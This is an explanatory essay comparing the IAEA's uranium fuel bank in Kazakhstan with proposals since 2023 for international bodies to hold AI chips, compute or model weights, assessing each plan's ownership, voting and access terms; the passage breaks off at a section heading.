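# International custody of AI computing power and model weights: could a nuclear-style fuel bank work for AI?

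## How does an international fuel bank work, and what is it for?

An international fuel bank is a stock of reactor fuel material that an international body holds for countries whose ordinary supply has failed. The best-known example belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Its Low Enriched Uranium Bank, or LEU Bank, holds 90 tonnes of uranium in eastern Kazakhstan. A country with nuclear power stations can buy from it if its other supplies have failed and it has kept to the inspection rules.

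Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have suggested a similar institution for AI. An international body would hold some of what advanced AI depends on, such as chips, computing capacity or finished models, and give states access on agreed terms. Part of the appeal is that states that can count on access may see less reason to build their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Backers of the nuclear fuel bank made much the same argument about uranium enrichment.

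### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises the share by turning the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, and the operator draws off the gas nearer the centre, which is a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so plants feed the gas through a large number of them in turn.

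Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, and anything above that counts as highly enriched. Weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90 percent uranium-235, and Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes 60 percent as a short step from it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, notes that the technology behind most civilian reactor fuel can also produce material for a weapon. To make bomb material, an operator passes the uranium gas through more of the same kind of machine to enrich it further.

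Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is already done when it reaches reactor grade, about 4.5 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring the few that real plants lose in their waste, those 7 are among about 156 remaining atoms at 4.5 percent enrichment and about 8 at 90 percent. Reaching reactor grade therefore removes 844 of the 992 atoms that must be removed to reach 90 percent. The standard formula for enrichment effort gives a somewhat lower share. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, about three-quarters of the work is done at 4.5 percent enrichment, and about 98 percent is done at 60 percent enrichment.

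An enrichment plant therefore gives its owner a fairly short route to a bomb, even if the owner built it to make fuel for power reactors, whereas a delivery of LEU does not as long as the buyer has no plant to enrich it further. Fuel banks rely on this difference by supplying buyers with LEU while keeping the means of making it elsewhere.

### Custody and inspection

The IAEA's work with nuclear material is mostly inspection. A state owns and keeps its uranium, while the agency's inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's own accounts. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors can raise an alarm, but they cannot stop a government from moving the material, and their information becomes outdated once they lose access. Iran is the current example. The agency stopped verification there when the military attacks of June 2025 began, and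 by the end of that month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2026). Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. By November 2025, according to Reuters, the agency was calling an accounting of Iran's stock "long overdue".

Custody is a stronger arrangement than inspection. A custodian physically or cryptographically controls a resource and can use, release or withhold it. It does not rely on an inspected state to disclose where the uranium is, but it needs a building, guards and a country willing to host the building, so it depends on that country instead.

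Proposals for international custody date from the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more limited proposal to the UN General Assembly, that the nuclear powers contribute some of their uranium and fissile material to a common pool for peaceful use. Under the IAEA's statute, in force since July 1957 and reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members may make nuclear material available to the agency, which may store it in its own depots and supply it to other members.

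The statute's drafters saw that such a store could become a danger. Article IX makes the agency responsible for protecting the material it holds against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. It also requires the agency to spread out its stores of special fissionable material, which includes enriched uranium, so that large amounts are not concentrated in any one country or region. A member that contributes material cannot require the agency to keep it separate or choose the project that will use it.

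### Three purposes of custody

A body may take custody of something for quite different reasons, and proposals for AI often run them together.

Sequestration means holding a resource so that nobody can use it. In May 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the *Financial Times* that Kazakhstan was open to storing Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to the Reuters account in Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The agency had put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks of June 2025. Iran has since refused to send it abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported on 11 November that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the country would not remove "a single atom".

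Under assurance of supply, the custodian holds a resource in order to supply it to states, and promises that a state that follows the rules will not be denied it for political reasons. Either a stock of the resource or a contract can back this promise.

Conditional access as leverage means supplying the resource only to those who accept some obligation, and stopping if they break it. Some early fuel-bank proposals required a country to give up its own enrichment before it could draw on the bank, and many of the developing countries that were potential customers objected, as the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015) recounts. The IAEA did not adopt the requirement, and has said repeatedly that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel facilities. The IAEA's statute also limits leverage by forbidding the agency to attach political,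 economic, military or other conditions to its help that are incompatible with the statute.

These purposes conflict. A sequestration store must stay closed to work, while a supply reserve is useful only to buyers who trust that it will open. Leverage requires a custodian that can refuse to supply, which is what a customer seeking assurance fears. The LEU Bank mainly provides assurance, but it also provides moderate leverage because only states in good standing with the inspectors can buy from it.

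### The LEU Bank from pledge to stock

NTI started the project in 2006 by pledging $50 million, funded by the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that other donors found $100 million. By May 2009 the IAEA had more than that in funds and pledges, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states' representatives, authorised the bank on 3 December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered a site in July 2011. Much of the next decade went into agreements with the host and transit countries, building the store, and a purchase that Jawerth's IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational* describes as the agency's largest single procurement to date.

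The bank became operational on 17 October 2019, thirteen years after NTI's pledge, when 32 full cylinders of LEU arrived from the French company Orano. Another 28 from Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national nuclear company, completed the stock on 10 December. Each of the 60 cylinders holds about a tonne and a half of LEU.

Ninety tonnes is enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or for three reloads, since operators replace only part of the core at a time. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years. The bank could supply one country through one dispute with its suppliers, but with about 440 reactors operating worldwide in 2021, it could not replace the market in a general shortage.

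Donors paid for all of this, about $150 million in total. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists $50 million from NTI, $49 million from the United States, €24.4 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway, and $400,000 from Kazakhstan, which also contributed in kind as host.

Estimates differ on how long the fuel bank's money will last. When the host agreement was signed in 2015, Yukiya Amano, then Director General of the IAEA, said that the contributions would cover the first ten years of operation, according to the agency. By the first delivery, the agency's estimate was 20 years, according to its announcement in The Times of Central Asia's *IAEA LEU Bank in Kazakhstan becomes operational* (2019). Jawerth gives 2036 as the end date. Twenty years is the better estimate because the later figures replace Amano's,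 but those two figures do not quite match. Twenty years from the opening would run to 2039, and 2036 fits only if the count starts around 2016.

### Who owns the uranium and who guards it

The IAEA owns the uranium and controls its release but does not guard it. The uranium is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (also known as Ust-Kamenogorsk), Kazakhstan, a working industrial site that has handled nuclear material for more than sixty years. The plant's operator is primarily responsible for safety and security. It must comply with Kazakh law, meet the IAEA's safety standards and follow the agency's security guidance.

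In September 2025, three IAEA staff and three outside experts reviewed the bank, with officials from Kazakhstan's nuclear authorities and its National Guard taking part. The team concluded that all necessary safety and physical protection measures were in place and recommended some improvements. This account comes from *Mission complete* (2025) by Ulba Metallurgical Plant, the party under review, but it is consistent with everything else on record about the site. Routine upkeep is modest. The main recurring task Jawerth mentions is recertifying the cylinders, which must keep meeting international transport rules so that the uranium can be shipped at short notice.

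### How a country would buy

A country that wants uranium from the bank applies to the IAEA. The IAEA sets five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot obtain LEU on the commercial market, from another state or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection and would also cover the LEU from the bank.
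- The agency's most recent safeguards report found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board of Governors has no safeguards issue concerning the country under consideration.

The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board wrote the criteria in advance and does not have to vote on each sale. Once the request passes, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. In an earlier description in Nuclear Engineering International, the buyer paid the market price at the time of supply, and the proceeds went towards new stock. Charging the full restocking cost protects the reserve better, because replacement may well cost more than the market price during a disruption.

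After the buyer pays, the plant prepares the cylinders, and they go by train to a facility that can turn the contents into fuel. The bank sells uranium hexafluoride, so the buyer still needs a manufacturer to convert it into powder, press the powder into pellets and assemble fuel rods that fit its reactor. The bank would therefore solve only part of the problem for a country at odds with its fuel manufacturer.

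Under the supply agreement, the buyer may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor, and not for any military purpose. The buyer may not enrich the material further, reprocess it or transfer it without the IAEA's consent. The ban on further enrichment is important because much of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium has already been done in producing LEU.

### Keeping out of the market's way

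The bank must not distort the commercial market, and this principle shapes most of its other rules. A seller with donated stock and no need for profit could undercut the companies that supply everybody in normal times, which might leave the world's fuel supply less secure than before. The bank therefore sells only when every other source has failed, and it gives no discount. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*, the agency also took extra measures to protect the price it had paid for the uranium, so as not to move the world price.

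The IAEA's fuel bank is one of several arrangements for assuring fuel supply, and the others show that this does not require international ownership. Russia pays for and maintains a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, from which the IAEA can supply its members at the market price. That reserve is larger than the agency's own, with 120 tonnes worth roughly $250 million, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*. The United States also has its own reserve. The United Kingdom offers a guarantee that commercial enrichment contracts will not be interrupted, and holds no stock for the purpose.

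### The record so far

Nobody appears to have used the bank. The host plant said that no one had requested the reserve since it became fully operational in December 2019, the news agency Kazinform reported on 21 August of 2025 or an earlier year. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* repeated the statement. It probably still holds, because no public report of a request had surfaced by early December 2026, but the plant had not renewed it by then.

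The IAEA's fuel bank may have been a sensible purchase even though it has had no customers. The agency's secretariat wrote in January 2010 that the bank was "designed to be used rarely". But the lack of customers limits what anyone can learn from it. The agency has shown that an international body can buy a sensitive material, store it on a member's territory and keep it in good order. It has not yet had to judge a contested request or move the cylinders out during a crisis.

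More broadly, the bank's supporters hoped it would discourage countries from starting their own enrichment programmes. Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired NTI, said in 2015 that the bank gave countries an alternative to such programmes, and the US State Department expected it to reduce the incentives for the spread of sensitive technology. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan 2026* (2026) still describes the bank this way. It is much harder to establish whether the bank has changed any state's plans than whether it stores fuel as intended.

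### Chips, training, inference and weights

AI has no single ingredient that corresponds to uranium. The largest models run on specialised chips, many of them descended from graphics processors, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. One chip is not much use for frontier AI, so developers install thousands of them in data centres, with fast networks to connect them and a great deal of electricity to power and cool them. The whole assembly is usually called compute.

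Training produces a model. The developer starts with a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are initially random. Chips run text or other data through the function, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times, over weeks or months for a large model. At the end, the weights contain everything the model has learned. They are stored as a computer file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

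Inference means running the finished model. A user sends a question or a task, the chips calculate with the weights, and an answer comes back. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a service with millions of users can keep vast numbers of chips busy. So can a large team of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many of the same chips can be used for both training and inference. Users need only a connection to somebody who has the chips and the weights.

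Whoever holds the weights and enough compute can run the model without asking its developer. They can also train it further, which may remove restrictions the developer built in. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others guard their weights closely and sell access to inference.

An international custodian could hold chips, a data centre or model weights, and each would give it a different kind of control. If it stored chips in a warehouse, it could decide who gets them, but recipients would still need electricity, data and skilled engineers to use them. If it ran its own data centre, it could admit or refuse users from day to day. Model weights can't be used without chips, but once a copy leaves the custodian's control, its new holder can keep using it for as long as they have the compute to run it.

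## Who has proposed that an international body hold AI, and what would it hold?

Since 2023 several researchers have drawn up plans for an international body that would hold frontier AI or the means of making it. Most of the better-known plans describe a body that would build or buy AI and supply it continuously, and one describes a body that would mainly stop people from training more capable models. None is a fuel bank in the strict sense, which is a reserve that customers can draw on only when their ordinary supply fails. Some plans would have the body own chips or models, while others would leave these with their present owners and give the body a say over their use.

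### A distributor of AI

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed the earliest of these plans and cited the fuel bank as a model. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Their paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four institutions that the world might need as AI advanced. One of them, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would obtain advanced AI systems and distribute them to countries that might otherwise go without.

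The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies. Because frontier models cost so much to build, it could use money from member states and development programmes to buy access from leading developers, or to pay them to make what its members need. In that version it would hold contracts rather than machines. But Ho and colleagues also expect it to restrict the movement of its model weights, so they evidently also had in mind a version that holds its own weights.

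They gave the Collaborative two purposes. The first is economic development, because private firms may build systems that work badly in some languages, charge more than poorer countries can pay, or refuse the deeper access that local developers need to adapt a model. The second, which they called more speculative, is political. States could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A coalition with its own advanced AI might also make it less dangerous for any one country to fall behind in a race. In fuel-bank terms, the Collaborative would assure supply and use conditional access as leverage.

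Ho and colleagues cite two precedents for an organisation that holds a powerful technology: the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, the central body in the plan that Baruch took to the United Nations in 1946. They mention each once in the text and once in a footnote, and do not develop the comparison. The atomic authority would have had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, while the fuel bank supplies uranium only when the market fails. The Collaborative would fall between them, since private developers would stay in business but the Collaborative would routinely supply AI.

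Ho and colleagues had doubts about their own idea. The Collaborative would need technology powerful enough to affect international stability, and would have to share it with a broad coalition without letting it spread further. They thought it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had joined a wider system of AI rules. They also warned that lack of access is only part of what keeps poorer countries from benefiting. This is less of a problem for the fuel bank, whose customers already own reactors that can use its fuel. A country that receives an AI model may lack the data centres, trained people and local businesses to benefit much from it.

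### A joint project that ships weights

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, took the comparison with nuclear fuel further. The NPT in the title is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, described four institutions that could reinforce one another:

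- national regulation of the largest training runs
- an International AI Agency to set standards and inspect
- a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that the agency had not found compliant
- a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together.

Only the joint project involves custody. Its members would commit in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a very large cluster with them, and train a model on it. Belfield names the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as likely partners. The cluster would be in the United States, and the US national security community would run its physical, personnel and computer security.

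People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks this comparison is misleading, because CERN's work has little military use and frontier AI has a great deal. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, which places partner countries in three tiers according to what they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon. He considers voting models, including the one-state-one-vote rule of the IAEA's General Conference, but expects that the US government would make the main decisions and notify or consult the others. An ally that disliked a decision could object or withdraw. The LEU Bank, by contrast, uses preset criteria.

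The project could give users access to the finished model in two ways. It could keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send tasks to the model through an API (application programming interface). Or it could send the weights, under tight security, to a licensed operator in each member country. The operator, which might be a company or a public agency, would adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it in that country.

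Belfield compares this second route to a central enrichment plant that makes LEU and ships it to power stations. He likens training to enrichment, the trained model to the fuel, and the licensed operator to the power station. The International AI Agency would act like the IAEA's inspectors, making sure that nobody copies the weights or trains the model further to give it dangerous abilities. It would also oversee the joint project and the transfers.

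The comparison is useful because it separates the sensitive step from the product, as nuclear fuel supply does, but it has weak points. Belfield treats chips as the counterpart of uranium, a scarce input that governments can control. In one respect chips are more like centrifuges, because a training run does not use them up. The product also differs, since a reactor burns its fuel and the owner has to buy more, whereas an operator keeps its weights and needs the project again only when it wants a better model.

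Belfield also compares his scheme to an enrichment plant in regular production. He mentions a bank only in a footnote, where he notes some similarity between his scheme and Eisenhower's proposal for an international pool of fissile material. His joint project has no reserve for members whose supply is cut off. If the United States stopped supplying an ally, the ally would keep whatever weights its operator already held but would have no claim on the next model.

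Belfield's project would also handle chips. If its first models succeeded, manufacturers might sell their most advanced chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Once the project had used the chips for training, it could pass them on to licensed operators and buy the next generation. Private developers could join the project, build smaller models of their own, or build on the project's models. Belfield accepts that this would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one.

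Countries outside the alliance would get much less. Belfield thinks admitting adversaries, above all China, would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage. He would instead offer them shared risk assessments, test results and possibly inspections as reassurance. He notes a moral case for sharing the benefits with poorer countries, since everyone bears some of the risk, but he leaves open what those countries could bargain with.

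Belfield ranked the joint project against a private one and a purely national one. It came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

### One project with a monopoly

Other authors would create a shared project and ban its rivals. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Only the consortium would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. This is closer to the atomic authority of 1946 than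 to the fuel bank, because the consortium would replace other producers rather than back them up.

The most detailed plan of this kind is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill that includes a draft treaty in plain English. He modelled the plan on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, and called it "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but its precision makes it easier to test than most other plans.

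The organisation's founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make China more likely to join later. Any other government could buy a share, and so could large companies.

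The organisation would pay one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would agree not to train models above a set size elsewhere without its approval. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of the arithmetic used in training. The organisation's own training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen, so that it would have a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

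The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that keep the rules, half in equal shares and half by population, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could not vote. The United States could therefore make any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what goals and limits to build into it.

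The requirement for six founders could be the only check on the United States in major decisions. If companies bought the whole 23 percent that is for sale, and their shares were left out of the count because they carry no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That is just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so it would need only the support of five more founders. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits the six-founder requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Negotiators who worked from the treaty text could unintentionally give the United States full control.

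In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes two safeguards against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists. First, half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Second, if it proves technically feasible, the organisation would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The note does not try to settle whether weights can stay secure in this form while a model is in use.

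These arrangements protect founders much better than customers. A non-member that stops training frontier models would be "in good standing". It would receive cheap but restricted API access, part of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Who is in good standing is a major decision, so it would be decided by the weighted vote.

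A country in good standing is rather like a customer of the LEU Bank, since both follow the rules and receive a supply in return. But the IAEA declined to require customers to give up their own enrichment, while MacAskill's Forethought plan would require outsiders to give up large-scale training, the nearest equivalent in AI. The plan gives the organisation far more leverage than the LEU Bank has, and potential customers would probably object, as they did to the early fuel-bank proposals.

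### Supervised chips in private hands

A quite different plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

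The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is a thousandth of the limit in the Intelsat plan and slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

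To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would place every sizeable cluster of AI chips in facilities that it had declared to an international technical body. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this size because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit but two years to reach the upper one.

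The chips would not pass into international ownership, and Scher and colleagues say that governments need not own them either. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented machines.

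Even so, the technical body would have more power than an inspector normally does. Members would have to give it 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for its approval. It could order them to concentrate their chips in fewer places or pause a training run that showed worrying results, and it could forbid anyone to scrap chips without supervision. A run between the two limits could start only if inspectors from both the United States and China were present and had approved it in writing. The body's role would fall between inspection and custody, because it could not use the chips or lend them to anyone but could often keep the owner from using them.

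The international body could hold some models itself. If it asked, a government would have to give it copies of any model from a monitored training run, including the finished version. The body would use these copies to keep track of what such models can do, not to supply them to other countries.

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's recommendations. Any state could join the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could attract members, but they rely more on pressure. States that stayed out could not obtain AI chips or the equipment to make them, and a state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, eventually, action to disrupt the project.

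This draft takes its precedents from arms control, including treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and IAEA inspections of declared sites. A fuel bank would add little to such a plan, because the aim is for states to accept a limit on what anyone builds, and a guaranteed supply would be at most an inducement to join. The closest form of nuclear custody, if any, is sequestration, but it would apply to the ability to train larger models, while the hardware remained in daily use.

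A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources starts from the same hardware but would bring most frontier compute together under one organisation. Its decision-making would at first follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. That community regulated mines and mills without owning them, so an organisation that followed this precedent could leave chips in national or private hands. The proposal is part of a deterrence strategy in which states discourage one another from racing ahead by being able to disable a rival's AI projects. It mainly addresses the balance of power between states, with assured supply for customers a secondary aim at best.

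### The dispute over nuclear models

Many specialists think that nuclear institutions are a poor guide to AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis titled their June 2023 article for Chatham House, a London think tank, "The nuclear governance model won't work for AI". Belfield cites it among six critical pieces, then answers what he takes to be their three main objections.

One objection is that governments do not agree about the danger of AI. When the IAEA opened in 1957, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but AI has produced no comparable event. Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that systematic testing of models will provide better evidence. His reply is reasonable for an inspection agency, which needs states to agree on what to look for. It is less convincing for custody, because a government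 that considers frontier AI vital to its security may for that reason refuse to let anyone else hold it.

Critics also say that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count and seal as they do uranium. Belfield accepts this about finished models but not about the process of making them, because frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible data centres. Many steps in the supply chain for their chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the main international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An international body could therefore find and control the hardware, at least as long as the best models need so much of it.

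Belfield acknowledges that his argument depends on this last condition, and Scher and colleagues show how it could weaken. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 400 five years later, for the same training time. The newest models might still need enormous clusters, so an international body could continue to supply the computing power for them. But to keep a particular capability from spreading, it would have to control smaller and smaller groups of chips.

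The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. This is a better defense of the agency's inspectors than of its fuel bank. The bank has apparently had no customers, so its record is no evidence that the IAEA would supply a country during a dispute.

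In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, defended the comparison in a different way. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She found 43 works and sorted them by the problem they addressed: early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

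Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. States controlled nuclear research from early on, while private companies lead in AI, and AI changes much faster than international institutions usually do. Hatz also reports that other researchers have found limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and there is no nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights.

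But she argues that these differences matter less than critics suppose, because most of the 43 works do not propose copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts, as the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does from the theory of mutual assured destruction. Under that proposal, states hold back from seeking dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Other works use the nuclear record to widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. Leading officials and scientists seriously considered ideas like the Baruch Plan in the 1940s, so a proposal for an international monopoly of computing power is not absurd on its face. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" borrows from Eisenhower's more modest scheme.

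One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see an AI plan with the same effect as fair. This is directly relevant to any scheme that gives the United States 52 percent of the votes or the main say over a joint cluster. Another study points out that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite extreme secrecy. A custodian of model weights would also face spying by states.

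Hatz's central argument is that the differences between AI and nuclear technology can be instructive. If a policy worked for uranium but would not work for AI, the reason is worth knowing. This is persuasive, but it only justifies studying the fuel bank and gives no reason to expect that a copy of it would succeed. Her sample of 43 works also favours the comparison, because she included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. The sample therefore shows how people use the analogy, but can't be used to estimate how often it misleads.

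The fuel bank has played little part in this argument, which has mostly been about inspection and arms control. Hatz lists safe use, standards, technical research, safeguards and cooperation as what scholars hope to borrow from the IAEA, but not fuel supply. Deciding whether an "IAEA for AI" would work would therefore not settle whether a fuel bank for AI could.

Hatz's method can still help with that question. The LEU Bank depends on particular properties of its uranium: it stores well, is used up as fuel, and cannot be made into a weapon without an enrichment plant. Chips lack some of these properties and weights lack most of them, which may be why no author has proposed simply storing either in a warehouse.

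### The plans beside the LEU Bank

Members of the LEU Bank have a narrow right to buy uranium and take on few obligations in return. The AI plans generally offer more, but they also impose more obligations and leave the decisions to fewer countries.

| Institution | What it would hold | What it could do | Who belongs | What non-members get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank (existing) | 90 tonnes of LEU | Owns the stock and sells it under criteria set in advance | IAEA member states | No right to buy |
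| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | AI systems, either its own or under contract | Distribute systems, set prices and restrict the movement of weights | Governments and companies, possibly only states that accept AI rules | Possibly nothing, if access is the reward for joining |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | The only permitted project for advanced AI | Develop advanced AI under a monopoly | States that sign | No share in the benefits, which go to signatories |
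| US-led allied project (2024) | Jointly bought chips, a cluster in the United States and model weights | Train models and license national operators, with the US government making the main decisions | The United States, its allies and companies | Reassurance but no access for adversaries; terms for poorer countries remain open |
| Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | Copies of some models; chips stay with their owners | Approve chip transfers and medium-sized training runs, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Any state that joins | No AI chips, and possible sanctions |
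| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Models, and data centres spread over the founding countries | Own and deploy models; founders hold shutdown switches and parts of the encrypted weights | Nine founders, plus governments and companies that invest | Restricted access and some profit if they stop frontier training; otherwise no AI trade |

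## Can computing power be kept in reserve like uranium?

Uranium suits a reserve because it hardly changes. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 704 million years, so about two atoms in every hundred million decay over 20 years. The steel cylinders age sooner, so they are periodically recertified, as Jawerth describes. Demand is also steady. A reactor that runs on fuel enriched to 4.5 percent today will normally run on the same fuel in 20 years, and 90 tonnes will still fill its core.

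Like uranium, AI chips can survive for years in storage. But newer chips outperform them, and the largest models take more computation to train every year. A stored chip also cannot be used until somebody installs it in a working data centre.

### Closer to centrifuges than to fuel

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute to uranium in an appendix. It describes two parallel production lines. In one, uranium ore becomes low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the other, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above a given capability level. Both lines are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Belfield, a co-author, later based his joint project on the same idea.

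Sastry and colleagues qualify this comparison in a footnote, noting that chips are where the processing happens and data is the material being processed. They therefore also liken a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

For the purposes of a reserve, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, which makes the fuel bank hard to copy directly. Unlike the LEU Bank, a body that shipped chips would be handing over the equivalent of centrifuges, and a recipient with enough of them could train its own frontier model. A custodian could avoid this by keeping the chips in its own data centre and letting customers use them remotely.

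Even this version becomes less useful over time, because the computation used to train a frontier model keeps rising. The enrichment work needed for a bomb stays the same from one decade to the next, so an old centrifuge remains useful for as long as it runs.

### How long chips last

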